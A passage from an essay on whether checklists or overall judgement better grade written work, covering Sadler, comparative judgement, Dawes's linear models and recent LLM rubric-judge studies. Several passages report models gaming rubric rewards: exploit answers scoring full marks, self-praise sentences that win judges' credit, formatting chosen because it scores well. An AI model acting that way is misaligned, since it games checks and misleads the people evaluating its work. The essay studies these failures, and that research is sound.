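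Sibley set aside the question of whether a work is good, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), he later argued that qualities such as balance and comedy generally count in a work's favour, though either can be a defect in a particular case. Stephen Davies and John Bender go further. Davies proposes that there are principles for particular types of work, such as romantic symphonies or Hollywood Westerns, and Bender proposes that certain features merely tend to make works better. A checklist written for one task is a little like Davies's principles, because its author doesn't have to find features that improve all writing.

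The encyclopedia replies that critics could learn such principles only from works they had already judged good without them. If that is right, checklist writers also need some ability to recognise a good answer before they can write the items. The items may still work well once written.

### Lecturers who graded first

Sadler and Sibley relied on argument and informal observation. For *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) recorded 12 lecturers at two English universities thinking aloud as each graded two student assignments. Six taught teacher education, and the others taught history, English literature, business and performing arts.

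In almost every case, the lecturers reached an overall conclusion about the grade. None marked separate elements and then combined the marks. Typically, a lecturer noticed various features while reading and placed the assignment in a broad band, such as upper second class. Some settled on an exact mark almost immediately. Others kept checking the work, often using the written criteria. One had thought throughout that an essay was an upper second, then wondered if it might be a first and turned to the faculty's grid of criteria to decide. Another seemed to use the criteria mainly to justify a mark of 58.

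Seven of the 12 lecturers mentioned criteria while grading, but only six consulted a written copy, and five of those six taught teacher education. Four had no written criteria to hand, and two had them but didn't use them to decide the grade. When lecturers used criteria while reading, they mostly checked whether something was present, much as a judge does with a yes-or-no item. One put a double tick in the margin when a student explained why she had chosen to teach the Vikings. The same lecturer was inclined to give credit for a discussion of levels of history, which the criteria didn't mention, so there is at least one recorded case of the unlisted criteria that Sadler describes.

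These results support Sadler's account of how people grade but don't show that the grades were right. Bloxham and colleagues had no independent measure of the assignments' quality and didn't compare the lecturers' grades with a weighted sum. The lecturers were a small group of volunteers, mostly in the humanities and social sciences. Thinking aloud may also have changed what they noticed. In an earlier experiment on a different task, thinking aloud made people concentrate on the surface features of stories. Studies of school examiners, however, found that it had no significant effect on grades.

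Two-thirds of the lecturers also judged assignments by comparison with other students' work. After reading the second assignment, one lecturer decided that the first mark had been too low and changed the marks to widen the gap between them. Asking everyone to grade two assignments may have encouraged such comparisons, but some lecturers also referred to work from outside the study.

### Why comparison appeals to holders of this view

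If teachers judge whole works partly by comparing them, an assessment could ask teachers only to compare them. The idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who described a model of comparative judgement in 1927. Many judges compare many essays, two at a time, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale.

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, explain the simplest version. If essays A and B have perceived qualities $a$ and $b$, then

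$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = a - b$$

If A is 1 unit better, for example, a judge has about a 73% chance of preferring it, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The formula contains only the difference between the essays, so a judge's generosity doesn't matter. Someone who would mark every essay five points too low would still choose the same winner. The method assumes that judges make overall comparisons, that their individual biases cancel out and that one decision doesn't influence the next.

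Whitehouse and Pollitt credit Pollitt's *Let's stop marking exams* (2004) with first proposing comparison as a replacement for marking. He complained that adding up many "micro-judgements" tends to produce scores that are more consistent but measure the wrong thing. Comparison appeals to anyone who believes that quality belongs to the whole, because judges don't have to divide the work into parts and a feature that nobody predicted can still affect the result. Some AI benchmarks also judge complete work. The Remote Labor Index (2025), for example, counts how often an agent's finished freelance project is at least as good as a human professional's.

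Whitehouse and Pollitt asked 23 teachers and examiners to compare 564 geography essays on river flooding in pairs. Comparing every possible pair once would have taken 158,766 decisions. The judges made roughly 3,500, because the software looked for pairs of similar quality, where each decision was more informative. Instead of a mark scheme, the judges had two official statements of what matters in geography. The resulting rank order had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no measurement error.

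That figure shows that the judges' choices fitted a common scale, but the scale could still reflect something superficial. It's also unclear how much of the consistency comes from comparing whole essays and how much from judging each one repeatedly. Each essay went through about 12 comparisons, whereas an ordinary exam essay may get a single mark. Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* raises this possibility in its title.

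Another study that Whitehouse and Pollitt describe seems to count against the view that some qualities belong only to the whole. About 20 staff at an Australian school compared 30 stories by children aged 6 to 12. The resulting scale correlated at 0.92 with marks from an experienced examiner who used an established mark scheme. Supporters of comparison cite this as evidence that it works, but such close agreement also suggests that the mark scheme missed little of what the judges valued. But the test was easy, because a 12-year-old usually writes better than a 6-year-old on almost any measure. A stronger test would compare works that have similar criterion scores but differ in how well they hold together.

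### Whether anyone can check an overall judgement

The main objection to relying on overall judgements is that nobody can check or contest a judgement that the judge can't spell out. A student who loses marks for a missing bibliography can point to the bibliography, but a mark explained only by the comment that the essay "doesn't come together" is much harder to dispute. Whitehouse and Pollitt accept that a lack of visible criteria is a weakness of holistic judgement.

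Sadler replies that published criteria can give a false impression of openness. If a teacher chooses the grade first and adjusts the scores to fit, a student who disputes a score is disputing something that didn't determine the grade. This criticism is fair to the teachers he describes but applies less well to automated checklists, where a program calculates the total from the verdicts. Separate scores can also help people find mistakes. In the Polish law exam, for example, GPT-4o's mark and comment on legal provisions showed where its grading had gone wrong, which a single high grade would have hidden.

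People can still give reasons for overall judgements. Sibley lists seven ways in which critics support theirs. They point out a detail that others have missed, such as the tiny figure of Icarus in Bruegel's painting, or name the quality they want people to see. They link details to qualities, saying that certain lines and bright points give a picture its energy. They also use metaphors, make comparisons, gesture, and repeat themselves in different words. For a comparison, they might imagine a change, such as a lighter yellow placed further to the right, and ask if the picture would still work. An editor can do something similar by removing a paragraph and asking the writer to read the page again.

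Such reasons give the writer something specific to dispute, but they may not settle the dispute. Sibley concedes that a critic can try everything and still fail to make someone see the quality. The critic may then decide that the other person lacks sensitivity, but that is a weak answer to a student appealing a grade.

Comparative judgement offers a statistical check instead. The model predicts how often each essay should win, and Whitehouse and Pollitt explain that large departures from its predictions identify unusual judges and essays during the judging, so the organisers can investigate. But these statistics measure only how far a judge departs from the others, so they may flag both a careless judge and a careful one who noticed a serious error that everyone else missed.

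## The view that a better checklist would capture them

Another explanation is that the checklists were faulty. On this view, a poor answer scores well because the checklist's author left out an item, wrote one badly or combined the verdicts in the wrong way, and a more careful author could have avoided the mistake. The checklist for the light-switch instructions, for example, needed an item about turning off the power, and the checklist for the price-cut memo needed one on whether anything else could explain the rise in sales.

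It is easy to suggest such items after seeing the answer, but harder to write the right ones beforehand and combine the verdicts into a sensible score.

### What a sum of items can express

Suppose an answer's quality depends only on $n$ yes-or-no facts about it. However the facts interact, this formula reproduces the quality exactly:

$$f(s_1,\dots,s_n) = \sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} c_T \prod_{i \in T} s_i$$

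Here $T$ runs over every subset of the items, including the empty one, whose product counts as 1. For any other subset, the product is 1 if the answer meets every item in $T$ and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient $c_T$ is therefore a bonus or penalty for meeting that group of items together. The interaction term in Sadler's argument is the simplest case. With two items, its coefficient is

$$c_{12} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

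which is whatever remains after each item has had credit for what it contributes alone. Larger groups work the same way. To find a group's coefficient, take the quality of an answer that meets exactly those items and subtract the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it.

The drawback is that the number of coefficients can reach $2^n$, which is 1,048,576 for 20 items. A weighted sum keeps only the 20 single-item terms. Allowing pairs as well requires 211 coefficients: one constant, 20 single items and 190 pairs. Many of these may be zero, but someone has to find out which. Estimating all 211 from graded answers requires at least 211 different patterns of verdicts, while the training procedure of Gunjal and colleagues produces 16 answers to a prompt at a time.

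A weighted sum can't express that two items are useful only together. Suppose a user asks how to mix a two-part glue that sets only if it contains both resin and hardener. One checklist item is whether the answer mentions the resin, and the other is whether it mentions the hardener. An answer that mentions only one is useless, but it still earns points for that one.

| The answer mentions | Actual worth | Closest weighted sum |
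|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Resin only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Hardener only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1 | 2/3 |

If an answer with resin alone is to score 0, resin's weight must be 0. The same is true of hardener, but if both weights are 0, an answer with both also scores 0. The weights in the table minimize the squared error, and they still give useless answers a third of a point.

A pass mark solves this problem. If each item is worth half a point and an answer needs a full point to pass, only complete instructions pass. But a pass mark fails when an answer should do exactly one of two things, such as recommend either ibuprofen or naproxen, which people shouldn't take together. If each recommendation earns enough to pass by itself, an answer with both will pass too.

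The author could instead write a single item for whether the answer recommends exactly one of the two drugs. This is always possible, because any combination of yes-or-no facts is itself a yes-or-no fact. Supporters of better checklists are therefore right that some weighted sum of items can reproduce any verdict that depends only on such facts. However, some of those items will have to cover combinations of facts, so they won't be the small, separate questions that checklist authors usually aim for.

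The formula also requires the $n$ facts to include everything that matters. If one answer is better than another but both get the same verdict on every item, no choice of coefficients can give them different scores, so the list needs another item.

### When adding the points is legitimate

Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory about choices with several goals, gives a condition under which scores for separate features can be added. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), its standard text, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call this condition additive independence. It holds if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the chance of getting each good feature, not on which features come together.

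Suppose a coin toss decides which answer a reader gets, and the answers differ only in which of two items they meet. In one gamble, the reader gets an answer that meets both items or one that meets neither. In the other, the answer meets only the first item or only the second. Each item has a 50% chance of being met in both gambles. If the reader has no preference between the gambles, then $f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)$, so $c_{12}$ is zero and the items' separate contributions can be added.

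Someone planning a museum visit might be equally happy with a guide that gives both the opening hours and the ticket prices half the time and neither otherwise, and one that always gives just one of them. Someone mixing two-part glue would much prefer instructions that list both ingredients half the time, since instructions that list only one are never usable. This difference matters in reinforcement learning because it maximises an average score over many outputs. If a checklist gives half a point for each ingredient, a model that writes complete instructions half the time and blank pages otherwise gets the same average reward as one that always leaves out the hardener.

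Even when adding is legitimate, someone has to choose the weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks how to get to campus. One answer covers walking and taking the bus and mentions cost, while the other briefly recommends one option. Each answer meets a different two of the four checklist items. If the first answer's items are weighted 0.35 each and the second's 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, and nothing in the checklist shows which weights are right.

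A judge may pick a winner even when the checklist items conflict. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact item verdicts for pairs of answers and told them to choose an answer only if it was at least as good on every item and better on at least one. The models handled all the clear wins and ties correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the items conflicted. In a related test of three models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, this happened only twice in 9,720 judgements. Reasoning helped the models follow the rule, but it can't determine how much each item should count if the checklist's author never decided that.

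The same study offers some evidence that item scores and overall judgements agree more closely than they seem to. In the MultiPref dataset, people scored pairs of answers on separate criteria and also said which answer they preferred overall. Pan and colleagues looked at cases where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. People's overall preferences contradicted their own scores only 0.6% of the time, but contradicted the average scores of other raters 28.8% of the time on the same 2,707 comparisons. Some apparent conflicts between item scores and overall judgements may therefore come from people disagreeing about the items. But this test excludes every pair on which the criteria conflict, and a rater who already prefers one answer may score it higher on everything.

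### A theorem about fixed lists

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a limit on any list fixed in advance. Take any finite set of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_n$, which can be yes-or-no items or graded scales. There is always some quality function $R$, with real variation between answers, that has no correlation with any weighted sum of the criteria:

$$\text{Cov}\left(R,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i + \beta\right) = 0 \quad \text{for all } \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n, \beta$$

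Even with the best possible weights, the list then predicts $R$ no better than guessing the average every time.

The proof treats each way of scoring answers as a direction in space. Two directions are at right angles if their scores are uncorrelated. A list of $n$ criteria covers at most $n$ dimensions, and if there are enough different answers, the space has more than $n$. So at least one direction is at right angles to every criterion on the list, and the proof uses one as $R$.

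Suppose a checklist has two items, all four patterns of verdicts are equally common, and an answer is good when its two verdicts match and bad when they differ. Half the answers that meet the first item are good, and so are half of those that miss it. The same is true of the second item, so no weights help. Adding a third item for whether the first two verdicts match would capture the quality perfectly, but the theorem implies that the longer list would miss another quality.

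The theorem therefore doesn't show that every checklist must miss a particular quality someone can name, such as coherence. It starts with a list and then constructs a quality that the list misses. That quality may be something nobody cares about, such as whether an answer has an even number of letters. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer overall grading, because a single overall score is a finite list with $n = 1$.

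A single checklist may not suit every task. One that covers grammar, accuracy and concision may miss almost everything that separates good answers from bad ones on a new kind of question. Gupta and colleagues describe a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a shallow outline, because the model has learned that bullet points usually score well. Their system writes new criteria for each question before it scores the answer, and they report a 2.1% improvement on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better of two answers.

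The theorem doesn't prove that writing new items for each task solves the problem. The proof also covers a program that writes a list of fixed length for every prompt, because "meets the third item written for this prompt" is itself a fixed criterion. Gupta and colleagues informally conjecture that adaptive lists can avoid the difficulty. The survey by Chen and colleagues says Gupta and colleagues showed that fixed rubrics "struggle to approximate complex reward functions", which is broader than what they proved.

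### Why faults are harder to list than merits

A prompt often indicates what a good answer should contain, so a checklist author can list those things in advance. There are many more possible faults, and they depend on what the model writes. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checklist for a question about the capital of France that asks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. An item about the continent would catch this mistake, but not a wrong population or a made-up founding date.

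A general item, such as "the answer contains no false statements", covers all of these. But the judge then has to check every sentence instead of looking for one fact, and a yes-or-no verdict treats one small slip the same as ten serious errors. These difficulties may be another reason the medical checklists in the reward-hacking experiment gave so little weight to faults.

Training can also produce faults that no checklist author would have expected. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, mention earlier work in which models began to praise their own answers, with sentences like "The following advice is the most relevant". Judges often accepted these claims and gave credit for relevance. An item against self-praise is easy to write, but there would have been little reason to write one before self-praise appeared in a model's output.

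### How often checklists are faulty

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) studied the faults in existing checklists. Three experts examined 85 checklists from five sources, some written by people and some by models, and gave open-ended criticism. GPT-5.2 turned this criticism into a first set of categories, which the experts revised over four rounds until they found nothing new. The table lists the eight resulting faults and how often each appeared.

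| Fault | What it means | Human-written lists | Model-written lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses vague terms with no standard for judging them | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one item | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | Requires a fact check without supplying the fact | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63% | 20% |
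| Missing criteria | Leaves out an expected requirement | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | Counts the same requirement more than once | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 21% | 40% |
| Hackable | Makes a top score easy without better work | 0% | 13% |

Missing items were common in lists written by both humans and models, but so were badly written ones. Humans were more likely to be too strict or to test the wrong thing, while models were more likely to be vague. In a final round of labelling, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of the labels, but less often on whether a list was misaligned or rigid.

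These faults were only weakly correlated with bad verdicts. For two of the model-written sources, lists that led a judge to disagree with human preferences averaged 3.66 faults, compared with 3.15 for the others (a correlation of 0.16). The categories also don't show whether some qualities are impossible to list. An expert who noticed that a list failed to capture an essay's unity would probably have marked it as "missing criteria", whether or not anyone could write a suitable item.

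A revised version adds a ninth fault, miscalibrated weighting. Qi and colleagues had language models play a panel of five experts and rate how necessary each item was on 60 lists written by people. On 12 lists the panel's ratings didn't distinguish between the items. On 10 of the other 48, less necessary items tended to carry more points. An answer that failed one core item could still keep about 95% of the available score on average. When the researchers shuffled the weights without changing any wording, 16 of their 17 general measures of checklist quality didn't change. A reviewer who reads only the items could easily miss the same problem.

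### What happens when people write the items

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that better items would help. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no items for each prompt without seeing the answers. The items included requirements that the prompt only implied, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. Each judge model then chose between the answers with no list, with a list it had written itself, and with the annotators' list.

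| Judge | No list | Its own list | Human list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Seven judges were each 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human list than with their own, typically about 27. Since the judge and the procedure stayed the same, the items must account for the difference. More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 of its own lists instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human items per prompt, compared with 58.0% with its own full list.

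Five methods for generating checklists using models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written items, and more than half of the items each method produced matched nothing on the human list. The human items they missed often concerned whether the model should do the task at all. One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human list included an item on whether the answer identified the missing rate and requested it, while the model's list covered the arithmetic. An answer that assumed a rate of 3% therefore passed the model's list, and one that asked for the rate failed.

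The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why some judges without a list did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The models tested are also no longer the newest. The result also doesn't show that adding up the items works, because a judge with the list could still give the items any weight. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete replacement code that the list required, but preferred it for its better explanation.

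Accuracy with the human lists levelled off at about 85%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to judges' mistakes and ambiguity about which answer was better. Some of it could come from qualities that the lists missed, but the experiment can't separate these causes. In one case, two answers about hydration both met every item, and the judge had to find another reason to choose between them.

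*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists written by models on questions that had no honest definite answer. One question required an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the supplied evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a checklist that gave 20 points for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the checklist scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the gap in the evidence scored 36.

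Across 150 such tasks, an unsupported answer scored at least as high as an honest one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which of eleven models wrote the list. The strongest models' lists failed least often. On 45 harder tasks, every model's lists failed at least 36% of the time, while lists based on a detailed account of what the evidence supported never failed. That perfect result is partly guaranteed, because the same account was used to decide which answers counted as unsupported. The failure rates also depended heavily on which model checked for violations. For one set of lists and answers, changing only the checker's configuration gave failure rates of 33%, 76% and 67%.

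### Finding the missing items

If checklist writers can't predict every fault, they can look for answers that expose gaps in the list. In Yang and colleagues' method, a model tries to write a bad answer that meets every item. If a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, a third rewrites the list to catch the flaw. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the lists on nine sets of paired answers, scoring each answer by the share of items it met. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original lists to 77.1% with the repaired ones. On one group of tests, the lists grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items on average, so most of the gain came from better items rather than more of them. When the model only described possible flaws instead of writing bad answers, accuracy reached just 71.7%. The process depends on a model to identify bad answers that meet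 every item, so it can't find faults that the model misses.

Rezaei and colleagues update the list during training instead. Before each update, the model in training and a control model answer the same prompt. The control is either the original model or the version from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers and turns important differences that the list doesn't cover into new weighted items. After it removes duplicates, about eight new items remain, and the training procedure adds them to the human-written list.

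They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the extra items. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model compares answers, Qwen's win rate was 46.4% with the human list alone and 55.0% with added items from comparisons with the previous version. After a correction for answer length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Adding the same general requirements to every list lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 44.4%.

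Rezaei and colleagues give a short proof of why adding items should help. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of the listed items and some missing ones, and show that the error in each training step is at most the total weight of the missing items times a factor that depends on the model. If the missing weights total 6, adding a missing item with a weight of 2 lowers this limit by a third. A combination such as "mentions both resin and hardener" can count as a missing item, so the weighted-sum assumption is less restrictive than it looks. But they also assume that new items are correct and have the right weights.

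Some of the new items were broad. One was whether the answer avoided "over-specification and over-enumeration", which a judge can decide only by considering the whole answer. The method's items also come from comparing complete answers, although the final score is still a weighted sum.

The comparisons can also produce bad items. In one of the paper's examples, a checklist gives 9 points to an answer that says carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that training should also reward an answer for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too, so the new item would reward a false statement.

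## The view that judging by parts is more reliable than judging the whole

A third view is that when a reader dislikes an answer that did well on its checklist, the reader is often wrong. Overall judgements differ between graders, and features such as length and handwriting affect them even though these may have little to do with quality. If so, much of what a checklist misses is noise or bias, and scoring the parts is the better method even when the checklist is imperfect.

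### Simple formulas against experts

The oldest evidence comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared two ways of predicting an outcome, such as how well a student would do. Either an expert formed an overall judgement from a person's test scores and other records, or a formula weighted each piece of information and added up the results. The formulas predicted better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reported that he could find no study in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same information.

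One of Dawes's examples is admission to the University of Oregon's graduate programme in psychology. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings teachers later gave the same students, although just 23 students had comparable committee ratings. A formula combining three measures (an entrance test, undergraduate grades and how selective the applicant's college was) had a correlation of 0.38 for students whose data had not been used to set the weights. When Dawes gave the three measures equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.48.

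The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome in five such studies.

| Outcome predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
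| Teachers' later ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | – |

Researchers imitate a judge by finding the weights that best reproduce the judge's predictions, then applying those weights to every case. In all five studies, the imitation predicted more accurately than the judges. The improvement seems to come from treating every case the same way. The judges' choice of weights contributed little, since formulas with random weights of the right sign did about as well on average.

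Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look for and at rating each feature, but bad at combining the ratings. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

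Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admission. Formulas had an average correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for overall judgements. For university grades, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. For other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree, they were almost equal (0.47 and 0.46). A stricter correction for fitting weights to one sample removed the formulas' advantage on two of the five outcomes. In one sample of 38 students, teachers predicted better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54), but they had information that the formula lacked. Experts in the other studies often had extra information too, but they usually predicted less well than the formulas.

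### Why equal weights do well

Formulas that weight the same features differently often rank cases in nearly the same order. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are two features measured on a common scale, with correlation $r$. One grader scores each case as $x + 2y$ and another as $2x + y$. The correlation between their totals is

$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}$$

This is 0.80 if the features are unrelated and 0.95 if $r$ is 0.6, which was about the average correlation between the five criteria in the benchmark of expert consulting work. Disagreements about weights may therefore barely affect the ranking.

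Fitting the best weights also takes a lot of data. Dawes says that fitted weights beat equal ones on new cases only when there are about 15 to 20 cases for each feature. A 14-item checklist would therefore need 210 to 280 answers to the same prompt, each with a trustworthy grade, which few checklist authors will have.

Equal weights work when more of each feature predicts a better outcome whatever the other features are, a condition Dawes calls conditional monotonicity. Features can interact without violating it. In the ellipse experiment, the true value of an ellipse was $xy + yz + xz$, where $x$ is its size, $y$ its elongation and $z$ its greyness. Every term is an interaction, yet a plain sum of the three features correlated 0.97 with the true value. This weakens Sadler's objection that criteria interact, because many interactions leave a simple sum almost as good as the right formula.

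Other interactions between items make their sum useless as a measure of an answer's worth. In the example of the two-part glue, mentioning the hardener never makes an answer worse. If all four combinations of items are equally common, the number of items met has a correlation of 0.82 with the answer's worth. But if an answer should recommend exactly one of two drugs, a second recommendation makes a good answer dangerous, and the correlation under the same assumption is zero.

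Even a high correlation allows serious mistakes in individual cases. A formula can rank thousands of medical answers well and still score an answer that doesn't tell a man with chest pain to call an ambulance above one that does. Dawes mentions a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although none of the 29 clinicians in one study had outperformed the best such formula.

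### When there is no outcome to predict

Sadler objects that an essay's grade, unlike these predictions, has no outcome to check it against. Dawes had already considered such cases. Even when nobody can measure the outcome, people often know which features count in its favour, and a sum of those features is still more consistent than intuition.

His example is a dispute in Denver about which bullets the police should use. Officers wanted a bullet that stopped an attacker more reliably, and opponents objected that it caused worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which effects mattered, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them, and gave the effects equal weight. The winning bullet was more effective at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure than the one in use, and all sides accepted it. This shows that scoring by parts can settle an argument,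 but the case was unusually easy because the winner beat the old bullet on every count, whereas essays often improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

Most of the experts in these studies received much the same list of scores as the formula. The studies therefore tested how well people combine information, not whether they notice something that isn't on the list, as a reader does on finding that page 9 contradicts page 2. Dawes himself says that a formula can't replace the expert in deciding what to look for.

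Some of the outcomes were overall judgements too. The Oregon formula predicted ratings by teachers who knew the students, almost six per student on average, and supervisors' ratings are often the measure of job performance. So the research shows that quick forecasts from a file are weak, but it treats well-informed overall judgements, averaged over several people, as the correct answer.

### Halo, length and style

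The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the halo effect in human ratings in 1920. A lecturer who enjoys an essay's style, for example, may also overrate its evidence. Splitting a grade into parts doesn't help much if the same impression determines the score for each one.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 language models that scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on five official competencies. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained among a judge's five scores after removing the effects of each essay's general quality and each judge's severity. The average correlation was 0.26, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, their median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, which supports asking about each item separately. Models may be no more prone to halo than people. On two sets of English essays, no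 model showed more halo than the more affected of two trained human raters, but Sunkavalli considers this comparison unsettled because the measure depends heavily on its calibration.

Graders are also influenced by things unrelated to the criteria. According to Nagl's survey of legal grading, law exams get higher marks when they are longer, more legible and fuller of legal jargon, and people grading an exam second drift towards a mark they have already seen. Longer answers may be better, but legible handwriting is harder to justify as a reason for a higher mark. Model judges that compare two answers also tend to favour the longer one and to be influenced by which comes first.

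Graders are also inconsistent. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean no random error. A common marking scheme can help. In a German mock exam, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without one and 2.94 with one. Models are inconsistent as well. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a test in which models gave the same answer an overall rating ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent rating.

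Using several judges also reduces noise, without any checklist. The average grade of all 17 professors had a reliability of 0.96. Comparative judgement has the same advantage. However, averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, such as a preference for length.

### Reliability is not validity

The usual reply is that a score can be consistent and still be wrong. A program that grades essays by counting words gives the same result every time. In the Polish law exam, GPT-4o's marks were consistent but far too high.

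Sunkavalli's results show the same problem on a larger scale. Nine of the 12 models were consistent enough after a single reading, and the other three after two. But they differed greatly in strictness, and their average marks ranged over 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Each mark was the sum of five separate scores, so dividing the grade into parts did not make the judges equally strict. Repeating the scoring made each model's mark more stable but did not bring it closer to the human mark.

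Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models and two classifier-like "decision models" with human labels on 5,003 judgements of individual criteria. On all seven datasets that mostly used graded scales, the models agreed with each other more than with the human labels. When one of the decision models made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. A panel of such judges would look more reliable than it is because its members make the same mistakes. Errors in the human labels may explain some of the gap, but this is hard to tell from agreement figures alone.

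Low reliability limits validity, though. If a grade has reliability $\rho$ and its errors are random, its correlation with true quality can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$. This limit is about 0.76 for one law professor and about 0.98 for the average of all 17. Someone who trusts a single reader's overall judgement over a checklist therefore has to show that the reader's extra insight outweighs this loss.

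### Tests with language models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests the view by training models on both kinds of judgment. The researchers showed a large Qwen model answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 real user requests, asked how the answers could fail, and had it write a checklist for each request. The same model then scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on each item, with small programs checking things such as required keywords. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average. For comparison, they trained other copies of the smaller model in the same way but ranked the answers with a single overall score from the large Qwen model, or with Skywork, a leading reward model.

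| Benchmark | Before training | Overall score | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, requests fully met (lenient marking) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The comparison between checklist scores and overall scores is the most informative because the same judge gave both. Training on the overall scores lowered all five results, while training on the checklist scores raised them. The judge's scores for a request to translate a greeting into Spanish may explain why. It gave an overall score of 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages, but with the checklist it gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled one 0.

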